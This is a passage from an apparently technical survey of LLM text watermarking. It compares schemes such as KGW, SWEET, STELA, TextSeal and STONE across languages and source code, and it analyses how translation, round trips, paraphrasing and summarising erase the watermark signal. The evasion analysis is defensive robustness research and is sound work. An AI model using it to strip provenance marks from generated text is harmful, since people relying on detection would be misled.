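Two of their results support this. One control set the number of rounds by the model's own entropy and ignored grammar. Perplexity then changed by 0.079, compared with 0.46 for SynthID-Text, so most of the improvement didn't need grammar. In Arabic, the two cut-offs for λ are very close, at 0.454 and 0.519, so there is little difference between positions that get 5 rounds and positions that get 30, yet LUNA still came first there on all five quality measures. Using grammar does mean that the detector needn't run a language model. The entropy-based control was as good at detection, with an AUC of 0.9960, but its detector has to run a language model on every suspect text.

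### STELA, the green-list version

LUNA's predecessor, STELA, applies the same tag statistics to a green list. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*, multiply KGW's bias δ by λ, so the software favours green tokens strongly where grammar leaves several options and weakly where it doesn't. The detector weights each token in the same way:

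z = (Σ λ over green tokens − γ Σ λ over all tokens) / √(γ(1−γ) Σ λ² over all tokens)

If λ were the same everywhere, it would cancel out and leave KGW's ordinary z-score. Because λ averages 0.575 in English and 0.475 in Korean, STELA raises δ to about 3.5 for English and 4.2 for Korean to keep the average bias close to KGW's 2.

Unlike the LUNA study, the STELA study tested each of its three small models in all three of its languages. Averaged over the models, STELA detected 95.3% of the watermarked Korean texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 91.9% for KGW. In English and Chinese, its lead was less than one percentage point. In the later LUNA tests, STELA and KGW had the same average AUC of 0.9982.

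Detection rates differed more between models than between these two schemes. KGW detected 99.2% of the Chinese texts from Qwen3-0.6B, a model from China, but 92.8% of those from the Korean model HyperCLOVA X.

Both STELA and LUNA need a tagger for every language. LUNA uses five tagging programs and six sets of labels for its six languages. Anyone checking a text needs the same tagger with the same settings, the tokenizer, the table of λ values and the key. The LUNA paper proposes testing next on low-resource languages, which have weaker taggers and less text to count from. KGW and SynthID-Text don't need a tagger, so they can still watermark text in a language that lacks a good one.

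### A conflicting result for SWEET in Chinese

SWEET did very well on Chinese in the LUNA tests, but Yu and colleagues report that it detected none of their watermarked Chinese texts, although its F1 score on English was 99.6%. KGW had an F1 score of 99.1% on the same Chinese dataset.

| | Yu and colleagues | STELA study | LUNA study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B; Qwen3-0.6B; HyperCLOVA X 0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
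| Task in Chinese | Summarising short texts | Continuing news articles | Continuing Wikipedia; news |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Caught by SWEET | 0% | 87.2%; 99.0%; 85.0% | 99.8%; 100% |
| Caught by KGW | 98.8% | 96.2%; 99.2%; 92.8% | 99.8%; 100% |

All three studies took SWEET from the same open-source toolkit, MarkLLM. Yu and colleagues used a larger model, a different task and a stricter threshold, any of which could lower the catch rate. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a catch rate of zero, since KGW still caught nearly everything under the same conditions. Even a random detector would catch about 1% of the marked texts at that threshold, or 5 out of 500. SWEET caught none and had an accuracy of 50.0%, so it labelled virtually every text as unmarked.

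The settings don't explain this, and someone would have to rerun the experiment to find the cause. Until then, the zero is poor evidence that SWEET doesn't work in Chinese, since it worked with all four models in the other two studies. Its weaker results in the STELA study weren't specific to Chinese. With Llama-3.2-1B, it detected 85.0% of the English texts, a slightly lower share than in Chinese.

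### Smaller languages and text quality

The widest same-language test uses TextSeal, Meta's version of the Gumbel scheme (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026). In the original Gumbel scheme, the same prompt always produces the same answer. TextSeal avoids this by switching at random between two secret keys as the model writes. The detector computes a score under each key and combines the two.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested TextSeal on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 1,000 questions from CaLMQA, a collection of culturally specific questions in many languages. It reports the watermark's strength as an exponent, so a strength of 3, the threshold for detection, means that an unmarked text would score that high once in a thousand times.

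The median strength was above the threshold in all 17 languages, including English (15.2), Arabic (18.3) and Chinese (20.5). Hindi had the weakest mark at 6.1, which still corresponds to odds of about one in a million. The strongest marks were mostly in languages with little training data, such as Pashto (32.4), Tswana (34.4), Kirundi (35.1) and Hiligaynon, a language of the Philippines (42.4). The samples were small, with about 70 texts for each larger language, 39 for Kirundi and 7 for Papiamento.

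The mark was strongest in the languages the model is weakest in. This is probably because a model that is weak in Kirundi, for example, spreads probability across many possible next tokens at almost every step, and high entropy strengthens any watermark. If so, the strong mark is partly a sign of poor writing. Answer length may also matter, since the same answer can take more tokens in one language than in another, and more tokens give a stronger score.

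*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern in rewritten text. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B rephrase Wikipedia paragraphs in four languages while applying the Gumbel watermark. They repeated this at three temperatures; a higher temperature makes the model's choices more random. Each cell below gives the median strength of the mark, on the same scale as before, followed by the similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten text, where 1 means identical.

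| Language | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.8; 0.960 | 3.8; 0.954 | 8.1; 0.946 |
| Spanish | 1.6; 0.949 | 4.4; 0.940 | 20.1; 0.921 |
| French | 0.8; 0.946 | 2.8; 0.937 | 19.7; 0.911 |
| Russian | 1.4; 0.908 | 5.0; 0.888 | 23.7; 0.836 |

At every temperature, Spanish, French and Russian text lost more meaning than English, and Russian lost the most. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a strong mark reduces quality more outside English, but the marks in those three languages were also far stronger at the highest temperature. Per unit of strength gained between the lowest and highest temperatures, Spanish and French lost less meaning than English, and only Russian lost more. Spanish, for example, lost 0.028 in similarity while the mark's strength rose by 18.5, whereas English lost 0.014 for a rise of 6.3.

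The evidence that watermarking loses more meaning than it does in English is therefore clear for Russian and weaker for the other two languages. Fernandez and colleagues also warn that their similarity score may be more accurate for English, which could explain some of the gap. Since the Gumbel scheme keeps the model's probabilities, much of the lost meaning probably comes from the higher temperature needed to embed the watermark.

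Readers may not notice any loss of quality from a watermark when a model writes its own text at its normal temperature. Sander and colleagues collected 6,000 human comparisons of answers with and without TextSeal in five languages and found no perceptible difference in quality. These comparisons are better evidence of what readers notice than perplexity or similarity scores, but they come from the team that built TextSeal.

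### When one token fills a fifth of the text

Neither the LUNA study nor the CaLMQA test included Tamil. The detector's arithmetic can go wrong in Tamil even on unwatermarked text. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each Tamil letter as three bytes. The letter த is E0 AE A4 and ம is E0 AE AE, and every other Tamil consonant also starts with E0 AE. A tokenizer with few Tamil entries may use one token for those first two bytes and another for the third, so the first token appears repeatedly.

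Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* that a single token made up 21.5% of their Tamil texts under the Llama 3 tokenizer, and that similar fragments were among the most common tokens in Bengali.

Suppose the detector uses one fixed green list with a chance rate of γ = 0.5, and this token happens to be green. In an unmarked Tamil text of 200 tokens, the common token accounts for 43 green tokens. About half of the other 157 tokens are green too, which adds 78.5, for a total of 121.5. The detector expects 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so

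z = (121.5 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 3.0

This unwatermarked text already scores three standard deviations above chance. The error grows with length, and at about 350 tokens the average unwatermarked text would reach the usual threshold of 4. That is a short passage when each letter can take two tokens. If the common token is red instead, z falls to about −3.0, and the detector may miss watermarked text.

The calculation applies fully only to schemes with a fixed list, such as Unigram. In KGW, the green list depends on the preceding tokens, so the common token is green in some places and red in others. If the common token followed ten different tokens equally often, with a new list after each, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical shift in z from this token would be about 1 in either direction. The shift gets smaller as the preceding tokens become more varied.

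Some versions of KGW use less varied green lists than their window size suggests. Mohamed and Gubri used a rule called minhash, which hashes each token in the window and uses only the lowest value to determine the green list. If the common Tamil token has a very low hash under the key, it determines the list whenever it is in the window. With a window of four tokens, this would happen about 62% of the time if the token were spread at random. Most of the text would then have the same green list, almost as in Unigram.

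Counting each combination of window and token only once removes the repetition within a text, but it also discards much of the evidence when a text reuses the same fragments. It doesn't remove repetition across texts either, and Fernandez and colleagues point out that every language has common word sequences that recur from one text to the next. If a key makes most of these sequences green, every text in that language gets a higher score, even without a watermark. The team tested 50 keys for each combination of tokenizer and scheme and kept the one whose scores on unmarked text were closest to the theoretical values. They then checked the false-alarm rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

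Mohamed and Gubri keep the key and correct the chance rate. They needed a correction because their detection method, STEAM, compares z-scores across translations into different languages, and a language with a raised score would win the comparison without any watermark. For each language and key, they measure the share of green tokens in 500 human-written texts. This share, γ_ℓ, replaces γ in the formula:

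z = (green − γ_ℓ n) / √(n γ_ℓ (1 − γ_ℓ))

In the Tamil example, γ_ℓ is 121.5/200, or about 0.61, so the average unmarked text now gets a z of 0. The new rate lowers the score of a text with 150 green tokens from 7.1 to 4.1, which is still just high enough to count as marked.

The correction works for an average text in one language. A message that mixes Tamil with English contains fewer Tamil fragments than pure Tamil text, so neither language's rate fits it. The formula still treats tokens as independent, so repetition remains a problem. The measurement also has to be repeated whenever the developer changes the key or the tokenizer.

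A detector can have a high AUC despite this kind of bias. If the bias raises the scores of marked and unmarked texts by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, and so does the catch rate at a threshold set on texts in that language. Park and colleagues set their thresholds separately for each language and source, so their Arabic figures don't show that a fixed threshold of z = 4 would be safe for Arabic. They say that anyone deploying a detector would have to calibrate it separately. The strengths that Milis and colleagues report are more vulnerable to this bias, because they come from a formula that assumes unmarked text behaves the same way in every language.

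## What happens to a watermark when the text is translated?

Translating a text into another language usually destroys a token watermark, even if the detector works well in both languages. Round-trip translation, into another language and back, often does less damage because some of the original wording returns. Papers often group both as translation attacks, but a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

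### Why the green count returns to chance

Suppose a model using KGW with a one-token window writes "the population of Berlin", and someone translates this into French as *la population de Berlin*. Most words in a translation are new, and their colours are unrelated to those of the words they replace. "Population" and "Berlin" are the same in both languages, but even if the tokenizer has a single token for each, they lose their mark because the token before them has changed. In the English text, the key and "the" determined whether "population" was green. In the French text, the detector computes the green list from the key and *la*, so "population" is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text.

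With γ = 0.25, a French translation of 240 tokens should contain about 60 green ones, however many the English original had. The Gumbel scheme and SynthID-Text fail in the same way, because they also derive their random numbers from the preceding tokens. Unigram uses one fixed list, so words spelled the same in both languages, such as "population" and "Berlin", keep their colours, but the words that replace the others may not match the originals' colours.

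Long names are a partial exception. In "Recep Tayyip Erdoğan", the later tokens follow the same tokens in both languages, so they keep their green lists. But they provide little evidence of a watermark, because the rest of the name is nearly determined once the model has started it.

He et al. set out two conditions that a watermark must meet to survive translation. If "house" was on the green list, the German word *Haus* is guaranteed to be green too only if the German words before it produce a matching list and that list treats *Haus* and "house" alike. SIR tries to meet the first condition by deriving the list from the meaning of the preceding text. Their extension of SIR, X-SIR, also gives a word and its translations the same colour.

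### A simple model of the loss

When a rewrite changes only some of the tokens, the loss depends on how many it changes and how many earlier tokens the software hashes. Suppose a share *d* of the tokens changes, each independently of the others, and the green list at each position depends on the *h* tokens before it. A position still counts as evidence only if its own token and all *h* earlier ones are unchanged. The share of the evidence that survives is therefore about

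(1 − d)^(h+1)

Where the watermark does not survive translation, tokens are green at the chance rate. If the text keeps its length, the z-score shrinks by the same factor as the number of green tokens above chance.

Take the earlier example of a 200-token text with 90 green tokens, where chance would give 50. Its z-score is 6.5, and the usual threshold is 4. If 40% of the tokens change, the model gives these results:

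| Earlier tokens hashed | Evidence left | Expected green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Unigram) | 60% | 74 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 36% | 64 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8% | 53 | 0.5 |

A longer text could make up for the loss. To get back to 6.5 after the same rate of edits, it would have to be about 8 times as long with a one-token window and 165 times as long with a four-token window.

The last row assumes that the software hashes all four tokens together. With minhash, the list stays the same as long as the token with the lowest hash value survives and no replacement has a lower value. At *d* = 0.4, this happens about 47% of the time. The marked token must also survive, so about 28% of the evidence remains instead of 8%.

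Real edits also tend to cluster. If the 40% of tokens that changed formed one continuous block, nearly 60% of the evidence would survive with any short window. The formula therefore probably underestimates how much evidence survives rewrites that leave whole phrases intact.

### Into a new language

He et al. measured cross-lingual consistency by the correlation between texts' watermark scores before and after translation, and by the relative error, which is the average of |after − before| / |before|. If translation halved every score, the correlation would be 1 and the relative error 50%. If it reduced every score to zero, the relative error would be 100%.

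Two models, Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B, continued 500 English prompts with 200 tokens each. GPT-3.5 then translated the continuations into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The experiment covered KGW, SIR and the unbiased watermark (UW), which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average and seeds its choices with the last five tokens. The table gives averages over the four languages.

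| Scheme | Correlation, Baichuan-7B | Correlation, Llama-2-7B | Relative error, Baichuan-7B | Relative error, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.05 | 0.10 | 93% | 90% |
| UW | 0.14 | 0.19 | 98% | 97% |
| SIR | 0.28 | 0.21 | 90% | 84% |

Of the 24 combinations of model, scheme and language, only one had a correlation above 0.3, and 21 had a relative error above 80%. SIR did best on average, which fits its design, but its watermark also lost most of its strength.

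Related languages had no clear advantage. With KGW on Baichuan-7B, the relative error was 98% for French and 95% for German, compared with 87% for Chinese and 92% for Japanese. French shares many words with English, but a shared word doesn't help KGW if the word before it has changed, as the Berlin example shows.

He and colleagues also tested translation from Chinese into English. Baichuan-7B summarised news and answered questions in Chinese, and GPT-3.5 translated its output. The AUC on the English text was 0.61 for KGW, 0.54 for UW and 0.67 for SIR. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts would catch only about 3%, 1% and 4% of these translations, respectively. Schäfer and colleagues measured similar rates on German translations.

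*Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. Before translation, KGW's detector caught 96.6% to 100% of the marked texts in each language at a threshold of z = 4. Translation lowered its AUC to as low as 0.55 for Arabic text translated into English. Unigram's lowest AUC after translation was 0.57, both from English to Arabic and from Arabic to English.

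They found that EXP, with a four-token window, did worse than KGW, with a one-token window, and they suggest that the longer window is why. Short windows also do better under the decay model. But Unigram has no window and still came close to chance in the worst cases, so shortening the window isn't enough to preserve the watermark. If a translation changes 95% of the tokens, even Unigram keeps only 5% of its evidence, and a z-score of 6.5 falls to 0.3.

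In the same study, Unigram wrongly flagged 12.4% of unwatermarked Chinese texts at z = 4, compared with 1% of English ones. A high Unigram score on a Chinese translation might therefore come from the language rather than a surviving watermark. KGW wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the unwatermarked Chinese texts.

Mohamed and Gubri tested translation into 17 languages and argue that it needs a different defence from paraphrasing. Translation replaces the overall mix of tokens, which a paraphrase leaves roughly as it was.

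### There and back

After a round trip, the text is back in its original language, and many words and short phrases may be unchanged. The length of the window then matters more.

*Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026) compares the decay formula with measurements. A model with half a billion parameters wrote 180-token answers to 30 prompts under each of three schemes. The Opus-MT translation models then took every answer through six separate round trips, some with one intermediate language and others with two or three stages. Of the 540 texts, 464 still scored above z = 4: 173 of 180 for Unigram, 165 of 180 for exponential sampling, and 126 of 180 for a green list with a one-token window.

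The study also counted how many windows came through unchanged. This count predicted the median surviving share of the signal to within 0.01 for Unigram, 0.03 for the green list and 0.07 for exponential sampling. The formula, which uses only the share of tokens that survived, happened to come closer for the green list but was off by 0.12 for exponential sampling. Across individual round trips, the window count correlated more strongly with the surviving signal (0.67) than the formula did (0.54). These results support the model's basic idea, but its assumption that edits are independent can cause sizeable errors.

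In *ChainMark*, Li-Chen and Kim (2026) reach the same formula for a different kind of watermark. Their key assigns every token in the vocabulary to one of five states, which form a cycle. At the roughly half of positions where entropy is highest, the model may pick only a token from the next state in the cycle. The detector counts the pairs of neighbouring tokens that move one step forward in the cycle. About a fifth of pairs should do so in unmarked text.

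Each piece of evidence is a pair of tokens, and it is lost if either token changes. Li-Chen and Kim prove that if each token is independently replaced at random with probability *d*, the z-score falls to (1 − *d*)² of its original value. This is the decay model with *h* = 1. The score halves when about 29% of the tokens change.

They then ran 300 watermarked texts through round trips with NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. The trip through Chinese changed about 81% of the tokens, and trips through French, German or Russian changed about 69%. The formula predicts that 3.6% of the evidence would survive the trip through Chinese and 9.6% would survive the others. The measured shares were at or above these predictions. In a separate test on encyclopedia-style answers, using a looser version of the cycle, 23% to 27% survived the trip through Chinese, compared with a predicted 7% to 9%. Li-Chen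 and Kim point out that translation preserves grammatical structure, so its changes aren't independent of each other.

In Li-Chen and Kim's main comparison, with 1,200 texts per scheme, the detector caught 72.8% of ChainMark's texts after translation into Chinese and back, compared with 19.4% for KGW and 18.0% for SWEET. All three used a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. When they adjusted the thresholds using real unmarked text, ChainMark's rate was 68.3% and KGW's was 13.0%.

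By the formula, ChainMark and KGW with a one-token window should lose evidence at the same rate. But ChainMark starts with a much stronger mark. Its average z-score is about 25, whereas KGW's detector missed a quarter of KGW's texts before any translation. ChainMark gets this strength by banning every token outside the next state at the positions it marks, which also raises perplexity. The median perplexity of its texts was 3.66, about twice KGW's 1.93. Li-Chen and Kim had no human readers judge the writing, so it's unclear how noticeable the difference is.

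### SynthID-Text and the choice of translator

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tested SynthID-Text by translating English text into another language and back. They used a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens each, and a small version of NLLB-200 as the translator. The F1 score for detection fell from 1.00 before translation to 0.711 after a round trip through Chinese, 0.738 through French, 0.813 through Italian and 0.819 through Japanese.

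These scores make the detector look better than it is. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, a program that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.667. After translation into Chinese and back, the detector caught 67.5% of the marked texts but also flagged 22.5% of the unmarked ones. Translation through Japanese gave a more usable result, with 71.5% caught and 3% wrongly flagged. Han and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score in each case, which someone using the detector couldn't do without knowing what had happened to the text.

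They first explain the good result for Japanese by the way translation programs handle Japanese word order. Their later tests point to the translator instead. For SynGuard, their own combination of SynthID-Text and SIR, they repeated the round trips with Google Translate:

| Intermediate language | F1 with NLLB-200 | F1 with Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.821 | 0.936 |
| French | 0.814 | 0.938 |
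| Italian | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| Chinese | 0.777 | 0.930 |
| Japanese | 0.848 | 0.942 |

With Google Translate, the differences between languages almost disappear. Han and colleagues conclude that translation quality matters more than the language. A good translator may return wording closer to the original. Han and colleagues didn't repeat the Google Translate test with plain SynthID-Text, so its scores after a better translation are unknown.

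One of their results seems to contradict the decay model. SynthID-Text still had an F1 score of 0.884 after a program tried to replace 70% of the words with synonyms. With a four-token window, changing 70% of the tokens at random should leave only 0.2% of the evidence. But the program stopped early if it ran out of valid synonyms, so 70% was an upper limit. The formula requires the actual share of changed tokens, which may have been much lower.

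### Round trips compared with paraphrasing

In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) compared translating text into French and back with paraphrasing it in English. They watermarked text from OPT-1.3B with four schemes. One, EWD, marks text as KGW does, but its detector gives more weight to high-entropy tokens. The table shows the AUC in each condition.

| Scheme | Unchanged | Paraphrased | English–French–English |
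|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| UW | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| EWD | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| SIR | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The round trip did more damage than paraphrasing to three of the four schemes. SIR was the exception, and it was also the weakest of the four after paraphrasing, even though its designers built it to withstand changes of wording. Different language models produced the paraphrases and the translations, so part of the gap may reflect how freely each model rewords a text. A more cautious translator might have done less harm than the paraphraser.

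Results for KGW after round-trip translation vary widely. Guo and colleagues found detection almost at chance, Li-Chen and Kim detected about a fifth of the texts, and in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks*, 70% of the texts watermarked with the one-token version still scored above z = 4. The choice of translator probably explains some of the variation. The last study translated sentence by sentence with dedicated translation models, which tend to stay close to the source, while Guo and colleagues used a general language model. The original watermarks also differed in strength. A claim that a watermark survives a round trip therefore means little without the name of the translator and the score before translation.

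### Translated summaries

People often shorten a text when they translate it, for example in a news digest. In *CLSA*, Ganesan (2025) measured detection on texts that software had translated and summarised to 15–25% of their original length. The tests covered Amharic, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili, with 300 texts per language. The AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.584 for KGW in Spanish, from 0.987 to 0.568 for SIR in Hindi, and from 0.971 to 0.539 for X-SIR in Chinese.

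Shortening alone weakens a watermark. Keeping only a fifth of a marked text, with no words changed, lowers a z-score of 6.5 to 2.9, which is below the threshold. A summariser removes more of the evidence because it also rewrites sentences and tends to use common words.

Ganesan attributes the loss to the combination of translating and shortening, but did not test summarising without translation, so it is unclear how much translation added. For Unigram in Hindi, the AUC fell to 0.417, so the marked summaries tended to score lower than unmarked text. Losing the watermark alone would give an AUC of about 0.5, so the change in length or wording probably shifted the scores as well. Ganesan checked the summaries only by their length and by informal reading, so it is also unclear how much of the original content they kept.

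## Why is source code hard to watermark?

Source code gives a language model far fewer choices than prose does. Python's grammar requires a colon after the condition in an `if` statement. Convention makes other tokens predictable. Programmers who load the NumPy library nearly always write `import numpy as np`, and *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an entropy of only 0.048 for the final "np".

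Mistakes also do more harm in code. Few readers would notice if a watermark turned "large" into "big", but one wrong token can stop a program from working. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with KGW. After `return`, the model's first choice was `sum`, which was correct. But `sum` was on the red list and `mean` was on the green list, so the software picked `mean` and the program failed.

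### The arithmetic of a forced token

With δ = 2, as in the earlier example, a green token's probability rises from 50% to 88% when the alternative is an equally likely red token, but only from 1% to about 7% when the red token has a probability of 99%. If the green token is the likely one, its probability rises from 99% to 99.9%. With γ = 0.5, these two 99-to-1 cases are equally common, so the green share averages 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

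If *g* is the expected green share, the number of tokens needed to reach a given z-score is

n = z² γ(1 − γ) / (g − γ)²

The table shows the result for z = 4. The last row uses a stronger bias.

| Bias | Probabilities | Green share | Tokens needed | How often the model writes the 1% token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.88 | 28 | – |
| δ = 2 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.53 | about 3,450 | 3.5% |
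| δ = 5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.80 | 45 | 30% |

Lee and colleagues used three sets of Python problems in which the human-written solutions average 57 tokens. If every token were a 99-to-1 choice, a detector would need about 60 such solutions to find the weaker mark. If every unlikely token broke the program, even that mark would lower the chance that a 57-token solution works from 56% to 13%. With δ = 5, a detector could find the mark in one solution, but that solution would contain about 17 unlikely tokens.

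Real programs mix forced tokens with open choices, and an unlikely token isn't always wrong. A watermark is easier to detect in a longer program, but every extra line is another chance for the watermark's bias to break the code.

Schemes that preserve the model's probabilities avoid the damage, but they leave little trace in forced tokens. Lee and colleagues tested EXP-EDIT, the scheme from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. The pass rate (pass@1), the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, was 33.6% with the watermark and 33.4% without. However, the detection AUC was 0.489, no better than guessing.

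The model had run at a low temperature, as is common for code. At a temperature of 0.2, a 60-to-40 choice between two tokens becomes 88 to 12. Raising the temperature to 1 increased EXP-EDIT's AUC to 0.733, but the pass rate was then only 19.3%. Unmarked code had a pass rate of 18.3% at that temperature, so the loss came from the temperature and not the watermark.

### Skipping or discounting forced tokens

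Lee and colleagues designed SWEET, the scheme with the conflicting results in Chinese, for code. It applies KGW's bias only where the next token's entropy is above a threshold. Its detector recalculates the entropies and counts only the tokens above that threshold.

Ignoring the forced tokens makes the watermark easier to detect. If a 200-token program had 30 even choices and 170 choices at 99 to 1, KGW would produce about 117 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, for a z-score of 2.4. SWEET would watermark and count only the 30 even choices. About 26 of them would be green, compared with 15 expected by chance, for a z-score of 4.2, just over the usual threshold.

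Lee and colleagues tested both schemes with StarCoder, a model for writing code, on MBPP, which contains short, basic Python problems, and DS-1000, which contains data-science tasks. For each scheme, they looked for the settings that gave the best detection while lowering the pass rate by about a tenth. The detection threshold allowed up to 5% false positives.

| Benchmark | Unmarked: pass rate | KGW: pass rate; caught | SWEET: pass rate; caught |
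|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6%; 40.2% | 32.6%; 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5%; 17.8% | 33.8%; 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9%; 15.2% | 23.7%; 38.4% |

SWEET detected at least twice as many programs as KGW with a similar drop in pass rate, but it missed most of the data-science code. Raising the detection AUC above 0.9 on DS-1000, a data-science benchmark, lowered the pass rate to 18.8% with SWEET and 8.6% with KGW.

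The entropy threshold has to suit the material. As the threshold rises, the pass rate approaches that of unmarked code. Detection first improves, then gets worse because too few marked tokens remain.

A threshold also treats all the tokens above it alike, whether the model had two plausible options or twenty. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the threshold with weights in its EWD detector. EWD's z-score has the same form as STELA's, but each token's weight is its spike entropy minus the lowest possible value. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, an even choice between two tokens gets about 23 times as much weight as a 99-to-1 choice, and a completely forced token gets zero weight.

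Lu and colleagues ran three detectors on the same KGW-marked texts. This table gives the share caught at 1% false positives.

| Text | KGW detector | SWEET detector | EWD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-like web text | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| HumanEval | 33.1% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| MBPP | 11.5% | 40.9% | 56.7% |

The same watermark that is nearly always detectable in prose is therefore easy to miss in short programs, even with the best of these detectors. Allowing 5% false positives raises EWD's detection rate on HumanEval to 69.2%. All three detectors were run on the same programs, so the choice of detector does not affect the pass rate, which was 31.0% on HumanEval and 30.4% on MBPP.

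Both SWEET and EWD have to run a language model on the suspect program to calculate its token entropies. Ideally they use the original model and prompt, because a request for a sorting function makes that function's tokens more predictable. A teacher who set the exercise may know the prompt, but someone who finds a program online usually won't. When Lu and colleagues replaced the MBPP prompts with one generic instruction, EWD's F1 score at a 5% false positive rate fell from 0.830 to 0.600, which means it caught about 45% of the watermarked programs, down from 74%.

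### Using the grammar

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, but not what that token does in the program. Several schemes therefore use the programming language's grammar.

*CodeIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) watermarks code with a message of up to 20 bits, such as an ID for the company that runs the model. It adds two bonuses to the model's logits. The first goes to about half the vocabulary, selected by a hash of the message and the preceding token. The second goes to tokens of the grammatical type that should come next, such as a keyword, a name or a punctuation mark. A small neural network predicts this type from the types so far. To read the message, the detector tries every possible message, about a million for 20 bits, and picks the one whose favoured tokens appear most often.

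The type predictor can misclassify unfinished words. If the model splits `range` into "ran" and "ge", the predictor may treat "ran" in `for i in ran` as a complete variable name and predict punctuation next. A large second bonus could then produce `for i in ran:`, which is valid Python but refers to a variable that doesn't exist.

Guan and colleagues recovered the message from 86% to 100% of programs, depending on the model and language. These rates don't measure false alarms, since the procedure also returns a best-scoring message for human-written code. Their dataset had no tests, so they judged quality with CodeBLEU, which compares a program with a reference solution. For Code Llama's Java code, the first bonus lowered the score from 29.0 to 23.4, and the second raised it to 27.1. For DeepSeek Coder's Python code, however, the second bonus lowered the score from 18.4 to 13.6.

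A program can resemble the reference and still not work. In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han (2025) ran CodeIP's output through tests. Its detection AUC was at least 0.945 on all four benchmarks, but its pass rate was 9.3% on MBPP+ and 1.8% on HumanEval+ (versions of MBPP and HumanEval with more tests), 7.3% in Java and zero in C++. The strength of the watermark probably explains much of the low pass rate. Guan and colleagues set the first bonus to 5 or 6, which multiplies a token's weight by about 150 or 400.

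Kim, Park and Han's scheme, STONE, is designed to leave the program's structure alone. It uses a list of keywords, operators, type names, whitespace, and brackets and other punctuation. At each step, the software draws a trial token. If it is on the list, the software applies no bias. Otherwise, the software adds δ to the green tokens' scores and draws again. The detector skips everything on the list and counts green tokens among the rest, which are mostly names, numbers and text. In the published algorithm, the second draw covers the whole vocabulary, so the bias can still occasionally favor a keyword.

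The table gives their results with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The first figure in each cell is a correctness score based on passing tests, and the second is the AUC. KGW and EWD have the same correctness scores because they mark programs in the same way.

| Benchmark | KGW | EWD | SWEET | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 0.499; 0.831 | 0.499; 0.965 | 0.502; 0.867 | 0.571; 0.982 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 0.573; 0.523 | 0.573; 0.730 | 0.574; 0.710 | 0.587; 0.777 |
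| C++ | 0.576; 0.621 | 0.576; 0.681 | 0.584; 0.641 | 0.622; 0.729 |
| Java | 0.387; 0.546 | 0.387; 0.646 | 0.413; 0.580 | 0.445; 0.721 |

STONE leads on both measures in every test, but its AUC stays below 0.8 on every benchmark except MBPP+. Those tests used a very light bias of δ = 0.5, which multiplies a green token's weight by 1.65. In a later test with a smaller Qwen model, *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.869 for STONE on HumanEval+. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 42.8% of the marked programs.

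Kim, Park and Han argue that entropy is a poor guide because keywords have the highest average entropy of any token type, so SWEET risks changing the program's logic. But in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) find higher entropy in names and values than in syntax tokens. Both findings can be right because Yu, Liu and Li group keywords with brackets, operators and spaces, which are very predictable and lower the group's average.

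The keyword figure overstates the case against SWEET. Kim, Park and Han found that syntax tokens made up 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected on HumanEval+, and most of those syntax tokens were punctuation and whitespace. Leaving syntax unmarked also wouldn't have prevented the error with `sum` and `mean`, because both are names and STONE would treat them as safe to mark. A rule based on entropy would have protected `sum` if the model had assigned it a high enough probability.

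### Detecting without the original model

Checking a program with SWEET or EWD requires access to the model, which a company may not want to share. Running the model also slows detection. On the MBPP+ programs, Kim, Park and Han measured total detection times of about 100 seconds for SWEET and EWD, compared with 13 seconds for KGW and STONE.

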